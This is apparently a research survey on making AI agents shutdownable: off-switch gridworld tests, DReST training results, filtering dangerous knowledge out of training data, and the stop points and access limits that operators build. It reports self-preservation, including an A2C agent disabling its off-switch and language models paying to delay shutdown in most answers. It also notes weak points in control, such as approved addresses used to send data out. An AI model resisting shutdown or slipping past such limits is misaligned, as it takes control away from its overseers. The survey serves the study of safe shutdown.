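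They also tested only goals that the model received in its instructions, such as repairing code. A model could acquire other goals in training, and those might give it a stronger reason to resist. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that further training can at least change how a model talks about shutdown. The study trained models on single answers that described shutdown as a loss of accumulated knowledge and unfinished work, then tested them in 36 scenarios, with conversations of up to eight turns. Another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation.

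The strongest effect came from training answers in which the model had a personal stake in continuing. One conversation scored 8 because the model clearly argued for its own preservation, although it neither refused to stop nor deceived anyone. Arguing against a shutdown is much less serious than preventing one, but a model that does well on a shutdown test may do worse after further training, so developers would need to repeat the test after each round.

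## Experiments: training agents not to care how long they run

Tests such as ShutdownMod measure how often a finished model stops, but not how different training would have changed its behavior. To find that out, researchers have to train agents in different ways and compare them. Most have done so in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

### An early off-switch test

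*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether agents would disable their own off-switch. The agent has to cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor. One square in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. The agent can disable this mechanism by stepping on a button, but that makes its route longer. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

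Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route past the button that disables the off-switch takes 16. The direct route earns 40 if the agent isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, which averages −30 when the two are equally likely. The longer route always earns 34, so the reward favours disabling the off-switch. Leike and colleagues judged the agents by a separate score, hidden from them, that counted only uninterrupted episodes. By that score the direct route is better, with 40 compared to 34.

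Of the two kinds of agent trained, Rainbow left the off-switch working and A2C learned to disable it. The difference comes from their learning rules, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. Rainbow descends from Q-learning, which ignores interruptions, so being interrupted in the corridor need not make it value that route less. A2C learns from what happens when it follows its own policy, and interruptions often left it stuck in the corridor. The result is a warning about language models because developers commonly train them with the same type of learning rule as A2C.

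Rainbow ignores interruptions, but this has a drawback in another of the gridworlds. There, an agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points, after which it moves at random most of the time and struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Leike and colleagues explain that a method like Q-learning values the flask as if the agent could still walk straight to the coin afterwards.

### Paying less for the same run length

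Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward meant to produce POST, the pattern in which an agent never ranks a longer run against a shorter one. They called it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. Their gridworlds contain coins and a button that delays shutdown by a few steps, so the agent can choose between a short run and a long one. It plays the same grid many times in a row, and a coin worth *c* brings a reward of

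λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

- *i* is the number of the current run.
- *a* is how many earlier runs in the series had the length the agent has now chosen.
- *k* is the number of lengths available.
- *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.
- λ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

Dividing by *m* makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The first factor rewards the agent for varying the length of its runs. If there are two possible lengths and the agent's first ten runs were all long, a perfect eleventh run earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if it is long and 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69, if it is short.

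Alternating between the lengths would work well, but the agent has no memory of earlier runs and every run looks the same at the start, so its best option is to choose at random. Over 32 perfect runs, an agent that always picked the same length would earn a total reward of about 16, while one that tossed a fair coin each time would earn a total of about 33 on average. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that earns the maximum reward under DReST chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as it can in each.

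Developers may not know *m* for a complicated task, but a rough estimate seems to be enough. When Thornley and colleagues left out dividing by *m* and made the coin for one length worth anywhere from a tenth to ten times the coin for the other, the agent still chose fairly randomly between the two lengths.

### Measuring the result

Two scores measure how well the training worked. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of randomness. If *p*(*l*) is the probability that the agent chooses length *l*, then

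Neutrality = −Σ *p*(*l*) × log₂ *p*(*l*).

With two lengths, an even choice scores 1, a 90:10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. (The earlier sense of "neutrality", never giving anything up to change how long a run lasts, is a different property, and this score does not measure it directly.)

Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

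Usefulness = Σ *p*(*l*) × (average coins collected in runs of length *l*) / (most coins possible in runs of length *l*).

Suppose an agent can collect at most 2 coins in a short run and 4 in a long run, and it chooses each length half the time. If it always collects the maximum, it scores 0.5 × 2/2 + 0.5 × 4/4 = 1. If it collects only 2 coins in its long runs, it scores 0.75.

Thornley and colleagues trained very simple agents, each on a single grid, and these learned to score well on both measures. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids of up to five squares by five and tested them on 200 new grids, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid. They used two training methods, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST agents with ordinary agents that were rewarded with the value of each coin they collected.

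| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

On unfamiliar grids, the DReST agents chose fairly randomly between run lengths, while the ordinary agents almost always settled on one. The DReST agents' higher Usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. Ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so they may have learned those grids too closely, and choosing randomly may have kept the DReST agents from doing the same. The way Usefulness is measured may also explain some of the gap. If ordinary agents mostly chose long runs, they had more steps in which to go wrong, while DReST agents made many short, easy runs.

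DReST also did not slow learning much. The DReST agents had to play each grid 32 times in a row, which left less time for other grids, but they overtook the ordinary agents on the test grids within the first tenth of training.

### What Usefulness leaves out

Thorstad objects that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 3. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects 3 coins. A neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages 2. If the long run yields 9 coins instead, the ordinary agent collects 9 and the neutral agent averages 5.

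| Coins in a short run | Coins in a long run | Ordinary agent | Neutral agent | Usefulness of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Both agents get the maximum Usefulness score because it compares a short run only with other short runs. An agent that collects the only coin available in a short run gets a perfect score, even though it could have pressed the button and collected 9. Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you will be richer if you don't pay, whether or not you go to jail, so you should not pay. Usefulness leaves out the button's effect on the length of the run, just as this argument leaves out the effect of not paying on the chance of jail.

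Thorstad adds that the loss has no upper limit, since the long run could contain any number of coins. This is true of the number of coins lost, but with two lengths the share lost can't exceed half, because the neutral agent still makes the long run half the time. With ten lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest run, an agent that chose evenly could lose close to 90 per cent.

Cullen and colleagues agree that the average number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. They chose not to use it because an agent could score well only by always choosing the longer run, and an agent with that preference might resist shutdown. Their other answer relies on Thornley's theory, in which a POST agent that is unsure how long it will run acts as if it could not affect the length, rather than choosing the length at random, so it can still plan for a long run. They have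 not yet tested whether such agents are useful in the ordinary sense.

This answer deals with the coin tossing but with only part of the loss. A neutral agent still won't give anything up to gain time, even when the extra time would be worth far more than what it gave up. Operators can avoid much of this loss by deciding how long an agent should run, which they would want to do anyway if they meant to keep control of shutdown. The loss will be greatest on tasks where only the agent can tell that it needs more time.

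### Language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and reported almost perfect scores in April 2026. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results. If the options are shuffled, a model that tends to pick whichever comes first will seem to choose at random between run lengths. In October they published an update, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, with new experiments on four larger models that reasoned briefly before answering.

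The models answered 2,048 multiple-choice questions in training. Each described a task, such as analysing a dataset, and let the model choose when it would be shut down and how good its work would be. DReST rewarded the model for choosing at random between the best short run and the best long run. On 500 questions about new kinds of task, the DReST models scored 0.65 to 0.88 for Neutrality, against at most 0.06 for models trained on the same questions with an ordinary reward. A model that chose perfectly evenly would average about 0.90 on this test, because the estimate used only eight answers per question. The DReST models' Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. This time the randomness was mostly genuine, since it persisted when the options stayed in the same order.

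A harder test asked whether the models would accept worse work in order to run for longer, a choice that never came up in training. One question gave these figures:

| | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | Score 3 (65% chance) | Score 9 (35% chance) | 5.1 |
| Spend time on a script that delays it | Score 1 (25% chance) | Score 7 (75% chance) | 5.5 |

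The script lowers the score by 2 whenever shutdown comes, so a neutral agent leaves shutdown alone. A model that wants the best average score writes the script. Thorstad's safety tax shows up here as the 0.4 points that the neutral agent gives up. The share of answers in which each model paid to delay shutdown was:

| | No extra training (%) | Ordinary reward (%) | DReST (%) | Ordinary reward, small gain (%) | DReST, small gain (%) |
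|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5 | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4 | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4 | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

The last two columns come from a follow-up in which delaying shutdown raised the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. Cullen and colleagues added it after noticing that DReST made the most difference when there was little to gain from delaying shutdown, so the larger effects in these columns are less surprising than they look.

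DReST moved every model in the direction the theory predicts, but none of them came close to being neutral. In the main test, they still paid to delay shutdown in 66 to 93 per cent of answers. Of the four models, gpt-oss-20b had the highest Neutrality score, 0.88, but it still paid three times out of four. An agent can evidently learn to choose evenly between fixed run lengths and still try to change its chances of being shut down.

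Several results count against the possibility that the training simply made the models more erratic. Two models fell below 50 per cent on the small-gain questions. Pure noise would not produce that in a model that started well above 50 per cent. The DReST models also changed the time of shutdown in at least 95 per cent of answers when that improved their work, but in at most 8 per cent when it made both their work and their average score worse. However, Cullen and colleagues could not make an untrained model equally random by other means, so they had no exact comparison.

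The questions include no objection to the delay. In one, the model could gain time by requesting extra computing priority, which many operators would consider proper. The high rates therefore show that the models were willing to trade quality for time, but not that they would defy an order to stop. A fully neutral model might fail to ask for time that its operators would gladly give it.

### From small grids to large models

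The grid experiments show that DReST can teach a neural network an unusual pattern of choice, and that the pattern carries over to new grids made of the same walls, coins and buttons. They provide very little evidence about resistance to shutdown, because a grid agent can't deceive an operator or copy itself, and has no information about people. The language-model results are more relevant but weaker, as one would expect if the pattern transfers only partly to new kinds of choice. Even these models only made hypothetical choices, with no real shutdown to avoid. Cullen and colleagues plan to try agents that carry out tasks on computers and websites.

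Some features of the method may be harder to keep in realistic training. DReST works only if the agent cannot tell what it chose in earlier runs, and an agent that keeps notes or shares files between runs might find out. It could then alternate between long and short runs, which would earn more reward than choosing at random but would not show that it lacked a preference. Repeating a long task 32 times would also take a lot of computation, although the language models trained with an ordinary reward also needed 32 answers per question.

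Another gap is that POST by itself does not stop an agent from creating other agents, as one of the researchers concedes in a comment below *Towards shutdownable agents*. An exact copy would also be neutral about how long it runs, and the researcher expects that making a capable agent without that neutrality would take a separate training process, which people could watch for. That may be true of new models, but an ordinary program that keeps a task running would need no training.

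Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI companies add DReST to their existing training tasks. The companies would give agents clear ways to affect how long they run, such as ending a run early or asking for more time, and reward them for varying the length. To show that DReST or any other training for accepting shutdown works, a developer would have to publish results for the same model with and without that training, tested on kinds of shutdown not included in the training. A high compliance rate for the finished model is not enough, because the model might have complied just as often without the training.

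## Experiments: leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Data filtering changes what a model knows, unlike DReST, which changes what an agent prefers. Researchers can test filtering by training two otherwise identical models, one on a full collection of text and one on a copy without the chosen topic. Most of these studies are meant to help keep people from misusing a model, for example to make a biological weapon. In a few, researchers change the training text about AI systems to see whether this affects the model's own behavior.

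### How filtering works

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering at this stage as follows:

1. They chose a topic, biology relevant to weapons. As a safer stand-in, they measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous facts.
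2. They used a language model to pick out technical terms from research papers on the topic, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92 per cent of documents passed this screen and needed no further check.
3. They used a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled documents, to score the rest for how likely they were to cover the topic.
4. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and made up the difference with other text, so that the total amount stayed the same.
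5. They trained a model from scratch on the result.
6. They tested it on the missing topic and on unrelated subjects.

The threshold determines how much harmless text is removed along with the dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues usually removed anything that scored above about 1 per cent, which came to 4.96 per cent of the documents in the last stage of training. In another version, a threshold of 50 per cent removed only 2.02 per cent.

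### What the filtered models no longer knew

The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns) and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The "strong" filter removed every document that failed the first screen, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage of training but used the classifier in the last stage.

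| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, last stage | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Score on weapons-related biology, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Score on weapons-related biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average score on general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the filtered models could not compare the possible answers, they did little or no better on the biology questions than the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. They did better when they were shown the choices, perhaps because they had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio test, so O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

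General ability hardly changed, and the weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. However, these tests measure recall of facts, so they don't show how much a filtered model would hinder somebody trying to build a weapon.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a smaller effect from an Anthropic experiment that filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on weapons-related questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering cut the model's lead over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject to remove.

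The Anthropic experiment also shows that it is hard to judge a filter before training a model on the filtered text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best of the six classifiers on artificial documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real training text, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained without filtering.

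### Finer filters and larger models

Removing a whole document from the training data wastes its harmless text, but keeping it may leave in a dangerous passage. Models can learn even from short passages, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens (words or parts of words), using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. One method kept medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

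With placeholders, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods set larger models back by a greater factor than smaller ones.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But the factor only measures how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one, and the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller filtered ones. If a developer keeps enlarging a model, the filter could therefore improve by this measure while the model becomes more dangerous.

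A filtered model also lacks the same knowledge for every user, so a developer who wanted to offer virology knowledge only to vetted laboratories would have to train two models. Roland and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving a model a removable group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on text about a subject mainly changed that subject's group. Deleting the group afterwards removed the model's knowledge of the subject about as well as filtering did. One training run with four such groups yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, because each group can be kept or deleted.

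When half the training text had no labels, the removable groups did better than filtering because the filter treated all unlabelled text as harmless. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

Outsiders know little about how much filtering AI companies do. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) released in 2025. But Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies reveal little about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from one model's training text, and leaves filters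 tailored to individual harms to future work.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. This doesn't require a new model, but it is usually easier to reverse than leaving the knowledge out from the start. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further (fine-tuning).

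O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of text like that removed by the filter. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred. Circuit breaking, an alternative to filtering, trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on weapons-related biology.

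Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each kind of model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with whole medical documents removed from its data needed 1.5 times as much as a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method. The figure was 3 times when medical words stayed in the training text but the model wasn't trained to predict them, and 13 times when placeholders replaced those words.

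Document filtering therefore had only a small advantage in this test, while O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage. Filtering did better in both studies, but they differed in subject, in the safeguards they compared it with and in how they measured recovery, so it is unclear how large the advantage generally is. Roland and colleagues also found that fine-tuning restored nearly all the knowledge that another unlearning method, MaxEnt, had seemed to remove.

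Fine-tuning can eventually undo filtering too. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and each of their attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors. They expect an attacker to have more trouble collecting suitable text, because the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at predicting them, but no worse at predicting other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of the lost ability, although larger models needed more computation to recover.

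Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made relearning harder by combining filtering with active suppression. While training a model on filtered text, they repeatedly adjusted it to be worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to recover as a model trained with filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that no filter can guarantee durability by itself. Even a filter that catches every dangerous document controls only what the model has learned from. How fast the model could learn the missing material also depends on its internal structure, which the filter does not determine. Developers therefore have to test each model by fine-tuning it.

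### Information supplied while the model runs

O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers to test whether filtered models could use facts they had never learned. The models did well when they received the summary with the question. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summary, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and summaries together. In a later forum post, O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, and expected even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

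O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous text with a search tool, a person can find it too, so the model may add little. This is a good argument if the person only needs to look something up, but a weaker one if the text is hard to understand, because a capable model could explain it and help apply it.

The same gap can be useful to a company that runs a model on its own computers. The company could let the model use a database of sensitive material in sessions with trusted users, and withhold it from everyone else. But the protection filtering gives against misuse would then depend on how well the company controlled the model's files and tools.

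A model might also work out missing knowledge from harmless text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this as an open question. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems less reliable for changing how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that removed toxic and other harmful text. Even after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies than unfiltered ones.

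O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on precise knowledge. A model may also need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

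Lacking knowledge of a subject does not necessarily make a model harder to control, though. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer other requests normally. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and refused hardly any ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused medical questions and ordinary requests at similar rates.

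Rathi and Radford think the first model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This ability is enough for a model to refuse questions on a missing subject, but it is less useful when a model has to choose between good and bad conduct, because both can involve familiar words.

### Changing what models read about AI

Training text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI systems might deceive people. A model told to act as an AI assistant might imitate what it has read. Chen and colleagues suggested filtering out documents that encourage misbehaviour and papers that describe effective strategies for it.

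In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both removing and adding training text in models with 6.9 billion parameters. For one model, they removed general discussion of AI and unfavourable portrayals of intelligent machines, which made up 9.30 per cent of the text in the main stage of pretraining and 7.88 per cent in the last stage. They trained two other models on the full text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved either badly or well.

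The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The added documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, to test whether the effect carried over. The models chose the harmful action at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
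|---|---|---|
| Full text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so even the model with bad examples showed no real preference for misbehaviour. The full text seems to have given a small model only a weak preference for acceptable behaviour. Removing discussion of AI strengthened that preference, and adding good examples strengthened it much more.

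The benefit lasted through further training. Tice and colleagues gave every model the same training in following instructions and behaving safely, then told each one to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model with good examples chose the harmful action in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on the full text. Even the model with bad examples did better than the full-text model after this training, possibly because the examples of misconduct had made bad behaviour easier to train away.

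The good examples reduced the average score on seven general tests from 49 to 45 per cent, while filtering reduced it to 48. Adding the good examples only in the final 1 per cent of pretraining lowered general ability less and worked nearly as well. The model then made harmful choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples were present throughout.

These results are weaker evidence about how models behave than the filtering experiments are about what models know. A missing fact limits what a model can tell people, whatever the model is trying to do, until somebody supplies it. But a model that picks the right answer in a written scenario may still act differently when it has tools and a task to finish. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for more realistic tests, and they trained only one model of each kind.

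### Knowing about oversight and accepting it

Tice and colleagues argue that a model may behave better if it has read about difficult choices and how a good AI system would handle them. Their good examples often described a system that considered a harmful action and rejected it. The model trained on filtered data had read almost nothing about such situations. Adding good examples and also filtering out discussion of AI worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

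For shutdown, this suggests teaching a model that people may stop it and that it should let them. A capable model would probably learn about off-switches anyway. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out some details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because those details could help a model infer when people are watching.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of such documents can be fragile. They tested models of up to 110 billion parameters in a fictional setting where a model assigns ships to trade routes. They first trained the model on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules even when this reduced profit, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

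In new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 per cent) favoured profit, that rate fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally, so an interview would not have revealed the difference.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that never came up in fine-tuning. One model followed these rules 53 per cent of the time with the documents and 19 per cent without them. Another followed them 37 per cent of the time with the documents and 26 per cent without. The improvement was smaller when the documents described these rules but gave no examples of them.

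A developer who relied on documents about accepting shutdown could have the same problem if even a few later training tasks rewarded the model for finishing its work after a stop request. Baines and colleagues did not test shutdown, and Tice and colleagues tested it only in written scenarios.

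## Deployed systems: the stops and access limits that operators build and laws require

People can stop a language model that ignores a stop request, because the model does nothing between replies. An agent works only while ordinary software runs a loop. The software sends the model its instructions and the results so far, runs any command in the model's reply, and sends back the outcome. Ending the loop stops the agent. The hard parts are reaching every place where such a loop is running and dealing with the effects of commands already issued.

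### Where people can stop a running system

Suppose a company uses an agent to move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, and the agent starts to corrupt them. The agent's model runs on another company's servers. People could intervene at six points. The times below are rough and assume that operators have prepared.

| Stop point | Who can act | How fast | What may keep running | Safe state |
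|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | The user | Seconds | Commands already sent to other computers | Every record is either fully moved or untouched |
| The agent's software | The machine's administrator | Seconds to a minute | Jobs the agent started on other machines | No half-written files |
| The agent's credentials | The administrator of each system it logs in to | Seconds to hours | The agent, with any access it still has | No open sessions, and no other program relying on the same key |
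| The model service | The company that hosts the model | Minutes to hours | The agent's software, perhaps with another model | Customers have switched to a fallback |
| The data centre | Its operator | Minutes or longer | The same service in other data centres | Data saved and essential work moved elsewhere |
| Copies of the model | Whoever holds each copy | As long as it takes to find them | Every copy that nobody has found | One secure copy kept for investigators |

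Cancelling the task ends the loop, but a command that has already reached the database may still finish. Engineers handle half-finished changes with transactions, groups of steps that take effect together or not at all. If a stop interrupts the move of a record after it has been copied but before the original is deleted, the software removes the copy. A transaction can't undo a sent email. For irreversible actions like this, designers have to decide in advance at which points a stop may take effect, as they would for the half-finished building in Soares and colleagues' example.

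An administrator can stop an agent's software without the model's cooperation. When told to stop a container, Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers, signals the main process to exit and, by default, kills it if it is still running 10 seconds later. The process can use those seconds to save its work, but it cannot block the kill. Killing the main process ends everything inside the container, but not a job the agent has scheduled on another server. Operators who give an agent its own container can therefore stop it more completely than those who run it in an employee's ordinary account.

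Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent log in to other systems. Revoking them leaves the agent running but limits what it can do. If a server checks each token with its issuer, revocation takes effect immediately. Many servers instead rely on an expiry time written into the token, so a revoked token keeps working until then. A 60-minute token revoked at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average. An agent also needs its own credentials, because revoking a password it shares with an employee locks out the employee too.

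The company that hosts the model can block one account, switch off one capability or withdraw the model from everyone. How precisely it can act depends on what it knows about its users. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Withdrawing a model from everyone still may not stop the agent in the example, because some agent software switches to another company's model when the usual one does not respond.

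Cutting the power to one data centre does not stop a large service, because large services run in several data centres and send requests to the others when one goes down. Engineers designed them this way so that they would survive accidents. The power cut would also affect every other customer in the building.

No single person controls all six points. In the example, the customer runs the agent, another company runs the model, and a third may own the building. Perez argues that control over AI agents is divided among so many parties that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. He proposes a legal duty to maintain a means of stopping at each site where an agent can be halted, and emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level.

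Many organisations seem to lack even the simplest of these stops. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way of shutting down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent. The company sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Some of these organisations may have a stop that they have never tested, but it could fail in an emergency.

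### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that keeps the only copies of a model's parameters, also called weights, on its own servers can end all use of the model by no longer answering requests. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer.

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 14-gigabyte file that fits on a memory stick and downloads in about 19 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The developer can close the download page, but existing copies will keep working. If 1,000 people had downloaded the file and 99 per cent deleted it on request, ten copies would remain, and their owners could make more.

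If a developer releases a model with software that checks for a stop signal before every reply, users can load the weights into other software that doesn't check. A limit on a released model therefore has to be part of the weights themselves, as it is when the developer filters the training data. Stolen weights pose the same problem, so a developer's power to withdraw a model depends on how well it has guarded the weights.

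### Limits on what an agent can reach

Access limits make an agent easier to stop, because one that can reach only a single machine cannot leave work running on ten others.

A sandbox usually lets the agent read and change the files in one working folder and few others. It can be a container, which shares the host computer's operating system, or a virtual machine, which has its own and is generally harder to escape. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This sandbox restricts both files and network connections, because either restriction is weak without the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret keys it found, and one with unrestricted file access could change the settings that confine it. Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. This figure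 does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevents, but it suggests that an access limit can make an agent more useful, since people can leave it to work inside the limit instead of approving each step.

Operators commonly restrict connections to a list of approved network addresses. A program outside the sandbox checks each connection and blocks any address that is not on the list. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, described such a list in 2025. By default, Codex had no internet access while the agent worked, although a set-up phase could download the software that the task required. Operators could also allow requests that fetch a page and block those that submit data. These restrictions make it harder for an agent to send information out but do not prevent it, because even a request to fetch a page contains text that the agent has chosen. Each approved address is what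 Lampson called a legitimate channel, and the agent might use it to send information that it should not.

Permissions determine what the agent can do with the systems it reaches. Security engineers usually grant only what the task requires, a rule they call least privilege. The agent in the database example needs to read the old records and add new ones, but not to delete anything. Without permission to delete, it can ruin the new database but not the old one, so the company can stop it at any moment and start again. A narrow permission can therefore provide the safe state needed for stopping an agent. Permissions can also expire at the end of the working day, in case somebody forgets to withdraw them.

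Some dangers come from a combination of permissions that are harmless separately. An assistant at a clinic may have good reasons both to read patients' records and to send email, but together these permissions let it email a record to a stranger. A rule about where data may flow can prevent this:

1. The software labels each record as confidential when the agent reads it.
2. It gives the same label to everything the agent writes afterwards.
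3. The email program refuses to send labelled text to anyone outside the clinic.

The second step has to be this strict because a language model can reword what it has read, and searching its messages for copied passages would miss the reworded text. But after opening one record, the agent can no longer send even a harmless message outside. Operators can reduce this problem by dividing the work between an agent that reads the records but cannot contact outsiders and another that writes to outsiders but never sees the records. Similar labels can protect against planted instructions, for example by preventing text from an unknown website from triggering a payment.

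All these limits hold only if the software enforcing them has no exploitable faults and the operator has set it up correctly. Operators also have to keep adjusting the limits, since each new tool may require another address or permission.

### Four questions about a stop

Even when a stop button works, people may not press it. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, gives the example of an escalator at a station near Boston. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Anybody can also press the button without cause, and the sudden halt may injure people.

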